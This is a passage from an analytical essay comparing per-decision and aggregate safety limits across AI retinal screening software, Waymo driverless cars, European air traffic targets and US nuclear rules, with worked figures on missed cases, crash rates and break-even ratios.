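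Later makers could use IDx-DR as a predicate, but several ran trials of their own. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the rival EyeArt received clearance in 2020 on the basis of a pivotal trial. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective studies of another, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. IDx's successor company developed a version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. These changes could have led to drift, but *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial at eight clinics, with endpoints registered in advance. Retinal software therefore has better evidence than a chain of comparisons on paper would provide, though the figures for all AI devices suggest that it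 is unusual.

### Missed cases at 10,000 and 10 million screenings

The table below applies the trial's error rates to a small screening programme and a national one. It assumes a prevalence of 20%, the approximate rate among participants enrolled before recruiters began to look for people at higher risk.

| | 10,000 people | 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
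| Missed, at the trial's error rate | 256 | 256,000 |
| False alarms, at the trial's error rate | 744 | 744,000 |
| Missed, if software only just met the targets | 300 | 300,000 |
| False alarms, if software only just met the targets | 1,400 | 1,400,000 |
| Undetected if nobody is examined | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Undetected if half see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% | 1,270 | 1,270,000 |

The larger figure is far above current use but conceivable. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* reports that more than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, and medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination. The maker of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed the system. If each clinic screened ten people a week, together they would screen about half a million a year.

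At 10 million screenings, the software misses 256,000 people with the disease, a thousand times as many as at 10,000, but it detects the disease in 1.74 million others. If half of the people screened would otherwise have seen an ophthalmologist as good as the best group in the earlier studies, and the rest would not have been examined, 1.27 million cases would have gone undetected, about five times as many as with the software. A limit of 10,000 missed cases a year would stop the screening after about 390,000 people and leave many more cases undetected. An aggregate limit on a diagnostic device therefore has to count the errors it prevents as well as those it makes, which requires knowing what care the patients would otherwise have had.

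Growing use can still make the balance worse. A clinic may screen the people at highest risk first, and those it screens later may have much less to gain. At a prevalence of 20%, there is fewer than one false alarm for every two cases found. At 5%, screening 10,000 people finds 436 cases and sets off 884 false alarms, or about two for every case. People with false alarms won't be treated unnecessarily, because a specialist examines them first, but they take up appointments that people with the disease need. The software's error rates are the same in both groups, so it would pass the same approval test.

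*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a sensitivity of 95.7% for EyeArt across 30,405 screenings in England. The English study used a different standard of comparison, so this figure can't be compared directly with IDx-DR's. But if we take it at face value and assume that the improvement lets clinics screen three times as many people, EyeArt would miss 258 cases among 30,000 people with a prevalence of 20%, two more than IDx-DR would miss among 10,000. It would also find 5,742 cases instead of 1,744. Total misses would stay almost the same while the benefit more than tripled, which makes screening much easier to defend than an air strike under a casualty limit.

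### The duty to reduce risk "as far as possible"

The trial targets for IDx-DR would be just as easy to meet if every rival missed only 4% of cases. European law contains a duty that can become stricter in that situation. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that makers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. That condition matters for diagnostic software because a developer can always reduce missed cases by making the program flag patients more readily. A program that referred everybody would miss no cases, but it would be useless as a test.

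The European Commission reads the duty as barring makers from considering cost. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let makers stop reducing risk once further reduction was no longer reasonably practicable. A later clarification required them to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The notified bodies' industry group complained that nobody could now tell when a maker should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs but record them in a separate document.

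In practice, a maker shows it has done enough by showing that its safeguards are "state of the art". If ordinary retinal software improves until it misses only 4% of cases, a company whose product misses 13% will struggle to argue that it meets this standard. The standard then rises with the technology, as an army's duty to take precautions does when it acquires better weapons. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the term is vague to the point of being circular and seems to mean something like current good practice in the industry. If so, makers set the standard for one another, and it rises only as fast as they choose to improve their products.

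Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have makers weigh costs and benefits openly and reduce risk as far as is reasonable. That would probably permit somewhat more risk on paper, but they think the strict wording is less effective than it sounds, because companies that can't meet it literally will fudge their compliance. The final text of the EU's AI Act falls between the two, requiring makers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". All of these versions apply to the design of one product, so a maker that has done everything possible to reduce the risk per scan may sell as many scans as it likes.

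### Lighter rules in Washington and Brussels

In 2026 the FDA reduced the amount of software it reviews. Congress had decided ten years earlier that clinical decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must make recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional check the reasons independently instead of relying mainly on the software. IDx-DR could not qualify, because it analyses images and nobody has to check its answer.

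On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new decision-support guidance, in which it interprets these conditions more generously. Under its 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to avoid review. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It issued this guidance as final without first asking for public comment. The same day it revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products. Both revisions let companies sell more products without review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). A day later the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

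FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that neither document specifically mentions AI. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance had argued that it imposed conditions Congress never wrote. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes the FDA on the need to "adapt to the times". None of these accounts mentions FDA evidence that error rates had fallen, though that phrase might hint at better software.

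The European Commission proposed its own changes on 16 December 2025. The proposal would rewrite Rule 11 so that software with a clinical benefit generally starts in class I and moves up only in listed situations. Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Covington's *European Commission Announces Long-Awaited Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* (2025) says more software could fall into class I and so avoid assessment by a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all of it would stay in class IIa or higher. Gleiss Lutz attributes the doubt to the draft's wording, which could put software in class IIa merely because doctors use it in "non-serious situations".

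An AI device counts as high-risk under the AI Act partly because a notified body has to assess it, so moving it to class I could remove both the assessment and the Act's high-risk obligations. The Commission had wanted to exempt medical devices from most of those obligations, but in May 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament agreed to keep devices subject to them. They also agreed that the Commission may limit the obligations where the device rules protect patients equally well.

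The Commission's reasons were mostly economic. In a March 2026 summary, Laurence Amand-Eeckhout of the Parliament's research service writes that an evaluation had found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks, legal uncertainty and delays in getting devices to patients. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year. On software, a Commission official told RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, that the aim was to match classes to clinical risk and the international matrix. This implies that the old rule put some software in too high a class from the start, an argument that doesn't depend on the software having improved.

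The proposal is not yet law, and the current Rule 11 applies until the Parliament and the Council agree on a final version. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's public health committee voted for a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The warning may be right, although the association's members earn money from such checks.

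The 510(k) comparison with an old predicate is an example of a fixed limit that restrains less as systems improve, but these changes are not, because officials revised the rules in both places.

### What monitoring after sale can add up

Approval comes before anyone knows how widely doctors will use a device, so total harm can only be counted later. European makers of devices in class IIa and above must write periodic safety reports, which include sales and an estimate of how many people use the device. These figures are at least a start toward estimating total harm. Under the Commission's proposal, makers of class IIb and III devices would update the reports every two years instead of every year, and makers of class IIa devices only when necessary. Software that moved down to class I would not need one, because makers in that class keep a simpler report.

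American device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about certain malfunctions. The agency publishes these reports but has no count of how often each device is used, so a hundred reports could come from a dangerous device that few hospitals own or a very safe one that thousands use.

Neither system is good at finding missed disease, the error that matters most in screening. A patient whose disease the software misses goes home with a reassuring result. If the patient's sight gets worse two years later, the doctor will probably blame diabetes, and nobody will file an incident report. False alarms are easier to find because a specialist examines the patient, but the specialist may work in another clinic and have no reason to tell the software's maker.

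Re-examining a random sample of the patients the software cleared would do much better. At the trial's error rates and a prevalence of 20%, about 3.4% of cleared patients have the disease. If specialists examined 1,000 of them, they would expect to find about 34 cases, and could then estimate that 10 million screenings had missed between 170,000 and 340,000 people. That range is wide, but a thousand eye examinations is little work for a national estimate, and a larger sample would narrow it.

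Even a good estimate for one product doesn't cover the others. Five companies could each report a stable error rate while the total number of missed cases grew every year. No company has a duty to add its rivals' figures to its own.

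## Driverless cars judged by harm per mile

The best reply to the worry that per-decision limits let total harm grow is substitution, in which a safer system replaces a more harmful one. Driverless cars are a good test of this reply because police have counted human drivers' crashes for decades, and Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes how far its cars travel with nobody at the wheel.

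### What the rules require

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer than they would have been without the cars. The second aim concerns total harm, so the government would have to count any extra traffic to assess it. That part of the Act is not yet in force, and detailed regulations are expected by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

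In June 2026, the UK government published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). They treat a careful and competent driver as better than the average one, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Assessors would look for behaviour such as anticipating hazards, much as a driving examiner does. Officials considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. They left it out because Britain has too few driverless cars for reliable statistics, a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and crash figures are available only after a car is on the road.

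The draft assumes that cars that meet the first aim will together achieve the second, but this follows only if they replace enough human driving. If they mostly carried people who would otherwise take a train, crashes would rise even though every car drove as well as a careful person. A yearly report must check both aims. The government also has a target of cutting road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, but no car's authorisation depends on it.

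The United States has no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is developing one, and Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says its content and timing are still open. Until then, NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls. In July 2026 it exempted Amazon's Zoox from equipment rules written for cars with steering wheels and pedals. To qualify, the vehicle's overall safety had to be "at least equal" to that of a car that meets every standard. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports that the exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and for commercial service, and can restrict either.

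| Rule | What a car must show | Maximum crash rate | Limit on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Act and draft principles | It drives like a careful and competent person | None | An aim, with no figure |
| US federal rules | It meets ordinary vehicle standards | None | None |
| US exemption for Zoox | It is as safe overall as a compliant car | None | Only a cap on vehicles |
| California permits | The DMV is satisfied that it is safe to operate | None | None |

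The Zoox cap comes closest to an aggregate limit, because limiting the number of cars also limits the total miles they can drive. But it applies only to vehicles that need an exemption. Waymo's current cars have steering wheels and don't need one, so the company can add as many as it likes.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. The benchmark for human drivers is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which implies 841 fewer injury crashes over the same distance. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95% lower, with roughly 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

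Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human rate to compensate. They then reweight it so that districts where Waymo drives more count for more. Crash rates are higher in dense city centres, so a citywide average would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison.

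Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes would change the result moderately, lowering the benchmark to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. That would be too harsh on Waymo, which must report every alleged injury, but a national estimate of 32% may not be right for these five areas. Waymo acknowledges this and says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

### What outside researchers accept and dispute

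The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions that companies had filed of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. For each real crash on a public road, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and they judged that 22% would have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. Their injury-crash rate was 81% below that of human drivers.

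That figure is very close to Waymo's 82%, although the underlying crash rates differ. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS team's is 1.27. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. They also counted fewer crashes against Waymo, so the two differences largely offset each other. Teoh and Kidd, of the IIHS team, had helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies, but the IIHS judged each crash independently.

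In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes in San Francisco was only 35% lower. Nearly half of the crashed cars were empty, which reduces injuries. No other company publishes enough mileage for the same comparison, so Waymo's record is weak evidence of how safe its rivals are. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a car "safe".

Harm per mile does not measure fault. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

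### How much extra driving would cancel the benefit

Suppose human drivers have *h* crashes per million miles and driverless cars have *w*. If driverless cars travel *m* million miles and replace *r* million miles of human driving, they raise the total number of crashes only when

w · m > h · r, or m/r > h/w

A car with 18% of the human crash rate would therefore have to drive about 5.6 miles (1 ÷ 0.18) for every human-driven mile it replaces to cause the same number of crashes. If Waymo replaced all of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, total driving would have to reach nearly 18 trillion miles before crashes rose. That is almost 150 miles a day for every person in the country.

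Waymo gives a different threshold of more than 80% growth in total driving. It seems to have confused the reduction in crashes per mile with the growth needed to cancel it. The growth needed depends on how much human driving the cars replace. It is 460% if they replace all of it and 46% if they replace a tenth.

The break-even ratio also varies a good deal with the city and the kind of crash.

| Comparison | Reduction per mile | Break-even ratio |
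|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis, serious injuries | 95% | 19 |
| Waymo's analysis, all injuries | 82% | 5.6 |
| The same, San Francisco only | 90% | 10 |
| The same, Los Angeles only | 65% | 2.9 |
| IIHS study, all injuries | 81% | 5.3 |
| IIHS study, all reportable crashes | 68% | 3.2 |
| The same, San Francisco only | 35% | 1.5 |

Studies of ride-hailing suggest how large the actual ratio might be. Alejandro Henao drove for Uber and Lyft in Denver and surveyed his passengers. He and Wesley Marshall (2019) estimated that ride-hailing produced about 84% more driving than would have happened without it, a ratio of 1.84. Drivers cover many miles with no passenger, and some riders would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. The consultant Bruce Schaller (2018) estimated a higher figure, 2.8 miles of private ride-hailing for each mile of personal driving removed. In a small experiment,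 Mustapha Harb and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week to imitate owning a driverless car. The participants' cars travelled 83% further.

At the Denver ratio, 184 driverless miles replace 100 human ones and cause as many injury crashes as 33 human miles would, so two-thirds of the crashes disappear. At Schaller's ratio, about half do. On present evidence, substitution is therefore quite a good answer to the worry about growing use, at least for injuries. It is a weaker answer in some cities. In Los Angeles, a ratio of 2.8 would cancel nearly all the gain in Waymo's own figures. In San Francisco, even the Denver ratio would leave more reportable crashes than before, most of them without injuries, though that result rests on only 25 Waymo crashes.

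The ratio is probably lower for now, because Waymo takes some of its passengers from Uber and Lyft, whose drivers also travel between fares. Waymo cites modelling studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce total driving. But if fares fall well below the cost of a human driver, people may travel more and the ratio could rise. Teoh and colleagues warn that added traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of fewer people being exposed to injury.

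The drivers Waymo replaces may also be more dangerous than average, such as people who have been drinking, or safer, such as sober professionals. If those professionals crash half as often as the benchmark, the break-even ratio falls from 5.6 to 2.8. Waymo says no public data allow a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

A limit on Waymo's total crashes would have worked badly. By June 2025, its cars had driven 96 million miles and been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag. A year later, they had driven 271 million miles and been in about 80 such crashes. A cap of 50 would have stopped the service during that year, and human drivers, who crash several times as often per mile, would have driven many of the remaining miles. A limit on total crashes makes sense on the roads only if it counts everyone's crashes.

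### Allowing cars that are only slightly safer

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the American research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They modelled road deaths under policies that allowed the cars onto the market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy saved more lives in the short term in nearly all the scenarios they modelled, and in the long term in all of them, sometimes by more than half a million. This is because people keep crashing while regulators wait, and developers improve their cars faster with experience on real roads.

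Added travel is a much bigger problem for that policy than for Waymo. If a car is 10% safer, 11% more driving cancels its benefit (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). At the Denver ratio, such cars would cause about 65% more crashes than the driving they replaced. Kalra and Groves can reply that an early loss is acceptable because the first cars will be few and will improve quickly. But that argument depends on later improvement, which a 10% rule doesn't require.

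The rule would also restrain less as the best cars improved. Suppose a new company launches a cheap service that is 10% safer than human drivers and takes passengers from Waymo. Its crash rate per mile would be about five times that of the Waymo trips it replaces, but it would still pass because the rule's benchmark is human drivers. A medical device maker gets the same advantage by choosing an old predicate device for comparison.

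### Who bears the risk, and faults a whole fleet shares

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless car safety, thinks it is not enough for the cars to beat human drivers on average. He has developed much of this criticism with the law professor William Widen, including in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

Average harm can fall while the risk to some road users rises. If driverless cars cut deaths among people in cars from 80 to 40 but raised deaths among pedestrians from 20 to 30, total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but ten more pedestrians would die, many of whom never chose to use the service. Britain's draft principles address this by ruling out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Waymo's record gives little sign of such a transfer of risk so far. Its analysis shows 93% fewer injury crashes with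 pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The IIHS study found a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes than for human drivers, but this finding rests on only three crashes and is consistent with anything from a large reduction to a tripling.

Koopman also argues that a good average doesn't excuse negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and hits somebody can't escape liability by citing 20 years of careful driving. Koopman and Widen want the law to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care and make the manufacturer responsible for its failures. This is consistent with the break-even calculation, because a company can reduce total crashes and still owe compensation for those it causes through negligence. Liability would also give a company with an excellent average a reason to keep improving.

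The most direct objection to using harm per mile is that every car in a fleet runs much the same software. A faulty update can put the same mistake into thousands of cars overnight, whereas human drivers make mistakes individually. An average over past miles is slow to reflect the change. Waymo's figures pool every version of its software, so if an update doubled the injury rate for the latest 5 million miles, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.68 per million miles.

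### California's freeway restriction

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101 in California, a state spokesperson told the Associated Press. Similar incidents had happened before, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where its cars had been doing it, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

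The company told Fortune that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they would have added nothing to a crash rate. The DMV acted on a pattern of behaviour instead. NHTSA had done something similar in July, when it wrote to developers about driverless cars that blocked ambulances or drove into emergency scenes. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the letter set no performance standard. In it, NHTSA described the problem as a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case, meaning that the cars lacked an ability they needed.

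Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, has argued against judging the technology this way. In a statement about the IIHS study, which Smart Cities Dive quoted, he called for consistent data over millions of miles instead of overreactions to a single viral video or an isolated incident. That is good advice about isolated incidents, but three cars entering the same closure on one day suggests a shared fault of the kind Koopman describes, which crash data can take a long time to reveal. If each entry into a work zone had a 1 in 100 chance of injuring a worker, 20 entries would probably injure nobody, while 100 more likely than not would injure someone.

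The favourable averages also leave out freeways. Waymo excludes them from its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and its driverless cars didn't use them at all during the IIHS study. Regulators could therefore accept every figure in both analyses and still not know whether Waymo was safer than human drivers on freeways such as Route 101.

No one knows how the restriction will affect the number of crashes, either. Some passengers will go back to human drivers for freeway trips, and if Waymo's cars were safer there despite the work-zone fault, crashes could rise. The DMV limited that risk by applying the order only to freeways and, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports, only until Waymo corrects the problems.

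## Air traffic and nuclear rules that count total risk

Britain aims for driverless cars to make its roads safer overall but has set no figure for this. Around 2000, European air traffic authorities with a similar aim decided how many accidents a year they would accept and calculated a permitted accident rate per flight hour from that number. American nuclear regulators instead limit the risk that each change to a plant may add, and they set that limit according to how risky the plant already is.

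### Turning a number of accidents into a rate

In 1997 a White House commission on aviation safety repeated a projection by the aircraft maker Boeing that, unless the global accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. Crashes would become more frequent because there would be many more flights, even though flying would be no more dangerous for any one passenger.

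European transport ministers adopted an air traffic strategy in 2000, according to ICAO's *Main Characteristics of the EUROCONTROL ATM 2000+ Strategy*. One objective was that the number of accidents caused by air traffic management should not increase. Air traffic management means the controllers, their procedures and equipment, and the equipment on aircraft that they rely on. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* points out that this objective in effect requires the accident rate to fall in proportion to traffic growth.

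EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, turned the objective into a number in a 2001 safety requirement known as ESARR 4. EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) gives the steps:

1. Take the average number of accidents a year from 1988 to 1999, and multiply it by the share to which air traffic management contributed directly. EUROCONTROL put that share at 2%.
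2. Forecast the number of flight hours in 2015.
3. Divide the yearly number of accidents by the forecast hours.

EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) set a maximum rate for accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes: 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one in 65 million hours. A contribution is direct if the accident would not have happened without it.

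For example, suppose Europe has 15 accidents a year of all kinds. Air traffic management would directly cause 2% of them, or 0.3 a year.

| Flight hours a year | Rate that keeps accidents at 0.3 a year | Accidents a year if the rate stays at 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.3 |
| 20 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.6 |
| 40 million | 0.75 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 |

The permitted rate halves each time traffic doubles, so it is an aggregate limit written as a rate. This helps engineers, who can design equipment to a rate but not to a yearly total for the whole of Europe.

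### How solid the figure is

The published numbers are at least consistent. EUROCONTROL also expressed the limit as 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, which implies an average flight of 1.49 hours, close to the 1.5 hours it used elsewhere. Its analysts later recalculated the target from different data, starting with 129 fatal accidents involving large Western-built jets worldwide between 1990 and 2002. They arrived at 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, 1.6 times the ESARR 4 figure, and called this good agreement given the uncertainties.

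The weakest input is probably the 2% share. EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* says that professional judgement determined the acceptable contribution of air traffic management, and that accident history was used to confirm it. A 4% share would double the permitted rate. The share also varies with the type of accident. In the rebuilt calculation, air traffic management directly contributed to 72% of mid-air collisions but only about 4% of crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. A period with one more mid-air collision could therefore give a noticeably different result.

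The permitted rate depends on the traffic forecast as much as on the accident record, because it holds total accidents steady only if traffic grows as expected. EUROCONTROL's analysts recommended using the high forecast, which was then 5.3% growth a year, against a most likely 3.7%. They therefore cut the permitted rate for 2015 to 55% of its 2004 level. If traffic then grew at only 3.7%, accidents would fall by about 18%, whereas a rate based on 3.7% growth would have let accidents rise by about 18% if traffic grew at 5.3%, even with everyone in compliance. EUROCONTROL advised countries to review their targets regularly, partly for this reason.

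Safety was also improving without any target. The fatal accident rate for those large jets fell by about 4.5% a year from 1990 to 2002. At that pace, the number of accidents would fall by about 1% a year if traffic grew 3.7% a year, but would rise slightly if traffic grew 5.3%. Boeing projected a crash every week by assuming that the rate would stop falling.

### Dividing the total

A limit on the whole system has to be divided up before it is much use to an engineer replacing one radar display. EUROCONTROL's explanatory material warns that a system "could be unscrupulously divided" into parts that each use up the full limit. Ten parts that each took 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ would together have ten times the permitted rate. ESARR 4 therefore says that its figure does not apply directly to individual hazards, but it leaves the method of division to national authorities and air traffic providers. *Multi-ANSP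 Safety Assessment*, a joint scheme that several providers later developed, assumed 100 hazards for each air traffic unit.

Dividing the limit between countries can allow accidents to rise in some of them. Under the non-binding 2004 guidance, a country could calculate its own rate by the same three steps. It had to use the European figure if its own was higher, but could choose either if its own was lower. Suppose two countries with equal traffic calculate 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, and both adopt 1.55 × 10⁻⁸. Their combined total is unchanged, but accidents in the safer country could rise by 55%. EUROCONTROL noted that some countries read the strategy as ruling this out, because they took "no increase" to apply within their own borders.

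ESARR 4 limits accidents rather than deaths because EUROCONTROL reasoned that the number of deaths depends on aircraft size, the geometry of a collision and the rescue services, none of which controllers can affect. This is fair to controllers, but deaths could rise under the limit if airlines switched to larger aircraft. ESARR 4 also requires providers that meet the limit to improve safety further whenever that is reasonable.

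### The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft

The aircraft certification limit for each catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour, regardless of traffic. EUROCONTROL's *Draft Advisory Material for the Establishment of a Risk Classification Scheme* (2008) quotes the European guidance on where this number came from.

Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a target of one in 10 million hours for all system failures together. But engineers could check a design against that target only after analysing all the aircraft's systems together. So the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in the guidance's wording, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allotted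 each a hundredth of the total.

The limit therefore began as a total for one aircraft and became a limit on each failure. If a more complex aircraft has 200 possible catastrophic failures and each is just within the limit, the total is twice what the regulators intended. The limit also stays the same however much people fly. At one system-caused accident per 10 million hours, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year averages one accident a year, and a fleet that flies 20 million averages two. Under the method behind ESARR 4, the larger fleet would have had to halve its accident rate.

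Aircraft have become much safer than their old targets require. *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets* (2016) observes that many aviation targets are decades old and that nobody has updated them to reflect the considerable improvement since. A new design could therefore be less safe than the current fleet and still pass. Airlines and manufacturers have strong reasons to avoid this that are unrelated to the target.

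### What became of the European figure

The European Union adopted much of ESARR 4 into law in 2005 but left out its numerical limit, because officials did not yet consider quantified targets mature enough for legislation. In 2006 EUROCONTROL agreed to develop a full set of targets at the European Commission's request. Its 2008 draft proposed a maximum of 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour for the air traffic system of 2020. This limit was stricter than a simple comparison with the 2001 figure suggests, because it covered accidents to which air traffic management had contributed indirectly as well as directly.

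The draft's arithmetic is hard to follow. EUROCONTROL said it had divided the existing accident rate by three, the improvement it thought traffic growth alone would require. But it forecast that traffic would grow by at most 73% by 2020, so dividing by 1.73 would have been enough. Dividing the starting rate of 1.16 × 10⁻⁷ by three also gives nearly 4 × 10⁻⁸, not the proposed target of 10⁻⁸. A tenfold reduction would come close to that target, and the Commission had a political goal of making air traffic ten times safer. The starting rate is also doubtful, since the median of the yearly rates the draft lists for 2001 to 2006 is almost three times as high.

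The draft target did not become a binding European limit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1035/2011* (2011) acknowledged EUROCONTROL's safety requirements in a recital. The regulation that replaced it in 2020 requires air traffic providers to set safety criteria for each change they make, and contains no accident rate for Europe as a whole. The aim of the 2000 strategy outlasted the draft target. A specialist quoted by Airport Technology said the design target of SESAR, Europe's programme to modernise air traffic control, was to keep the number of accidents the same even if traffic increases.

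### Too few accidents to check the limit

From 1999 to 2006, 29 European countries reported 40 accidents with a direct or indirect air traffic contribution. The yearly counts were 1, 8, 9, 4, 1, 10, 2 and 5. Flight hours grew by nearly a quarter in that period. Accidents did not obviously rise with traffic, but the counts are too small and erratic to show a trend. EUROCONTROL's *PRR 2007* recorded one accident with a direct contribution in 2007. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News* (2011), the regulators reported none in 2009 among aircraft over 2,250 kilograms and said that the absolute number of accidents with an air traffic contribution was decreasing.

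These counts are consistent with success, but they would probably look much the same if air traffic control were twice as dangerous as ESARR 4 allowed. European aircraft flew 14.7 million hours in 2007. At the permitted rate, the expected number of accidents would be 0.23 a year, or about one every four years. At double that rate, 63% of years would still have no accident. Brooker (2007), in *Are There Good Air Traffic Management Safety Indicators For Very Safe Systems?*, describes this as the drawback of an excellent safety record, because it is very difficult to estimate the underlying rate of mid-air collisions or to notice that it has changed. Brooker (2007) also writes, in *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges*, that safety targets had become extremely demanding while decision-makers had to judge safety on statistically incomplete evidence.

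Regulators therefore rely on models and on incidents that could have become accidents, such as near misses between aircraft, which are common enough to count. British authorities recorded 1,260 near misses involving commercial aircraft from 1990 to 2003, and the rate per flight hour fell by about 4.5% a year. EUROCONTROL's analysts thought this decline was a plausible guide to the trend in mid-air collisions, but noted that part of it might come from a change in how officials classified incidents after airliners began to carry collision-avoidance equipment.

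After two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in July 2002, a conference on air traffic safety looked at Europe's plan to raise standards in 41 countries. FlightGlobal reported that the conference concluded accident rates would not fall as planned unless investment in safety grew as fast as traffic.

### Limits on added risk at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986. For people living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of accidental death from all other causes, and the risk of fatal cancer should meet a similar test. Because deaths are hard to calculate, the NRC mostly uses two substitutes: core damage frequency, which is the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged, and the frequency of a large release of radioactive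 material before people nearby can get away, known as a large early release.

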